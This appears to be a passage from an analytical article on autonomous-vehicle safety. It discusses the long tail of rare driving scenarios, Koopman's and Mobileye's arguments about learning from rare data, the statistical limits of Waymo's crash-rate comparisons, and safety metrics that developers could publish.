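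The share of new kinds is therefore more informative as a trend, measured against a fixed list of kinds, than as an absolute number. If a developer keeps the list unchanged for a year and the share falls from 12 to 6 percent, the developer has some evidence that repeated updates are converging. Such a figure would also suit ISO 21448, which, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low and a plan for monitoring that risk after release.

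### The heavy tail

Koopman has argued since 2018 that fixing edge cases one at a time may never make a car safe enough. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two hypothetical worlds where a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In one, 100 kinds of surprise each occur once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. In the other, 100,000 kinds each occur once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, engineers have seen only about 1 percent of them, and fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

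The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish these worlds, even though both produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, so few kinds appear only once that the estimate is practically zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind seen, so the estimate is 99 percent. The number of surprises per mile would not differ between the two worlds until after the fixes.

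Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix repairs only the kind of surprise that prompted it. If each fix also covered nine related kinds, as when training on a falling mattress helps the model recognise other falling objects, the thousand fixes would cover about 10,000 kinds, and the rate would improve to one surprise per 1.11 million miles. If each fix covered a hundred related kinds, with little overlap, most of the surprises would disappear. So the disagreement is largely about how well models generalise, which developers can measure by testing on kinds they have left out of training.

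One reason to expect a long tail anyway is that many edge cases are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, as Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. For example, if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop and go on once the way is clear. But if the pole isn't fixed to the ground, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car must wait until the sign flips to "slow". A hundred ordinary features allow 161,700 combinations of three, though only a small share would change what the car should do.

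Koopman doesn't think developers need to catch every case, only enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. He thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible to reach at all. Until then, he argues, as he did in his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, cars need to recognise when something is unfamiliar. He now adds that they should ask a person for help. This would reduce the harm from the tail of rare cases without shortening it. It also depends on something machine learning is bad at, since models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

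### Why learning slows in the tail

Collecting a rare case doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published an analysis of this by two of its leaders, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). It considers a kind of example that makes up a fraction p of the training data. After T training steps, the learning signal from that kind of example is about p × T. The common examples add noise, because several actions are often acceptable in the same situation, such as merging now or a moment later, but each recording shows only one. Updates therefore keep pushing the model in different directions even after it has learned the situation perfectly. This noise grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions.

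For the signal to exceed the noise, T has to be at least about 1/(d × p²), so a kind of event ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i^β. The model's error then falls as T^(−(β − 1)/(2β)). With β = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With β = 1.25, which gives a heavier tail, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much.

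These numbers are for a deliberately simple network trained on random samples, and nobody has measured β for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose 1.25 as an example, and it happens to match the slow improvement of language models. The argument applies more strongly to planning than to perception, because there are many acceptable ways to merge but a stop sign is either there or not, although wrong or inconsistent labels would add similar noise to perception.

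The analysis is as much an argument for the data engine as against it. If engineers use triggers to raise a kind of event from one in a million training examples to one in a thousand, p rises a thousandfold and the required training falls a millionfold. This works only for kinds of event that a person or system has identified.

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, Mobileye's own tool for identifying why a driving model fails. A model that handles images and text examines the failures and proposes a cause in words, for example that the detector misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. Meteor then retrieves or generates many variations of the scene. If the driving model does clearly worse on them than on average, Meteor accepts the cause and adds the variations to the training data.

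The training goal therefore changes from minimizing average error to minimizing error on the worst kind of scene. This is much closer to what a perception contract requires. But Meteor can only find failures that it can describe, and it starts from failures in Mobileye's existing data, so it doesn't reach kinds that nobody has recorded. The post gives no measured improvement, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in the view that collecting more data isn't enough.

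### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence that repeated updates work is Waymo's crash rate, which has stayed far below the human rate while its mileage has grown almost fivefold. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with human drivers, at about 56 million driverless miles. The reduction was 92 percent at 170 million miles at the end of 2025 (Tsui, 2026, *ML at Waymo*), 94 percent at 220 million miles in March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and 95 percent at 271 million miles in June. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction was 82 percent at each of the last three dates.

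Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. It takes its own crashes from federally required reports and human crashes from police records in the same counties. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It counts all crashes, regardless of fault. Because people don't report many minor crashes, Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

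Waymo publishes the data for others to check, and the methods have passed peer review. But the comparison can't adjust for the time of day and includes hardly any driving in snow. It also excludes the freeways on which Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, and there are too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

The apparent improvement in serious crashes is also uncertain. At today's human crash rate, the 85 percent figure corresponds to about two Waymo crashes and the 95 percent figure to about three in total, so about two happened in the first fifth of the miles and one in the rest. Even if the underlying rate had never changed, at least two of the three would fall in the first fifth by chance about one time in nine.

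Each figure also includes all earlier miles, so a bad quarter would barely change it. Comparing the March and June totals gives a rough view of the most recent quarter. Human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes over those 51 million miles, and Waymo's total didn't rise. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true reduction of only about 63 percent.

The steady 82 percent for injury crashes is more informative, because there were about 180 of them. It means many releases, in more and more places, didn't make the cars noticeably worse. If updates were regularly moving the cars into situations they handled badly, with each shift larger than the last, this number should have worsened.

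But it doesn't show improvement either. One possible reason is that nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. There were 88 of these against a human benchmark of 169, a reduction of only 48 percent, compared with about 89 percent for all other types. Waymo doesn't say how often its car was in front, but better perception can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi. The reduction also varies by city, from 90 percent in San Francisco to 65 percent in Los Angeles, so expanding faster in Los Angeles could lower the overall figure even if the cars drove better everywhere.

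It is also unclear how much of the record is due to the data engine. Waymo's cars have lidar, detailed maps and remote assistance, obey speed limits, and are never driven drunk. A fleet with all of this and no retraining might also have few crashes. Waymo pools the releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare. It uses separate tests before each release, rather than this comparison, to decide whether the release is safe enough.

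### Why a low crash rate doesn't show that a contract holds

A crash usually requires perception to overestimate a distance, the planner to have too little reserve, and the other road user to fail to get out of the way. A contract limits only the perception error, so it can fail often without causing many crashes.

Suppose late detection of stationary vehicles causes 0.02 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. An update triples the rate of late detections, raising the crashes they cause to 0.06, but reduces all other injury crashes by a tenth, from 0.65 to 0.585. The total falls slightly, to 0.645, even though the contract for stationary vehicles now fails three times as often. If the company later raises the cars' speed because the total fell, late detections could become much more dangerous.

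Rare kinds of failure can be even harder to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. A car that always fails to avoid such riders may still have an excellent average distance between failures, because it seldom meets one. If Waymo's cars met one every 50 million miles, they would have met about five so far. Five more injury crashes on top of 180 would be well within chance variation.

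### What a company could publish

A company could answer most of these questions with data that it already collects or could easily collect:

- How far each release moved the data. During a staged rollout, the company can compare the speeds and distances at which the old and new versions meet pedestrians, junctions and stopped vehicles. Dividing each shift by the previous one gives an estimate of k. Shifts of 8 and then 4 metres, each accurate to within 1 metre, put k between 0.33 and 0.71. If they were accurate only to within 3 metres, k could be anything from 0.09 to 1.4.
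- The share of incidents that are of a new kind, using a list of kinds that the company fixes in advance. The incidents should come from randomly kept clips as well as from triggers, and the company should report dangerous kinds separately.
- How often each contract failed on fresh driving after the release, next to the rate that the company predicted beforehand, with the number of encounters behind each.
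- How many repaired kinds of failure came back within a year, and how many times the cars met those situations in that period.
- How the model does on kinds of edge case that engineers left out of training on purpose. This would show whether a fix for one kind helps with others, which decides how much Koopman's tail matters.
- Crash rates for each quarter and city, in addition to the running total. Waymo's downloadable data may already allow outsiders to calculate some of these.

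None of this would reveal how the model works. Waymo already publishes its miles by area and a list of its crashes, so the main addition would be counts of ordinary encounters that went well. The figures would take time to become precise, because estimating the share of incidents that are of a new kind to within about 2.5 points takes 1,000 separate incidents. A company that published the figure after every 250 incidents would have a typical error of up to 5 points, enough to hide a fall from 12 percent to 8.
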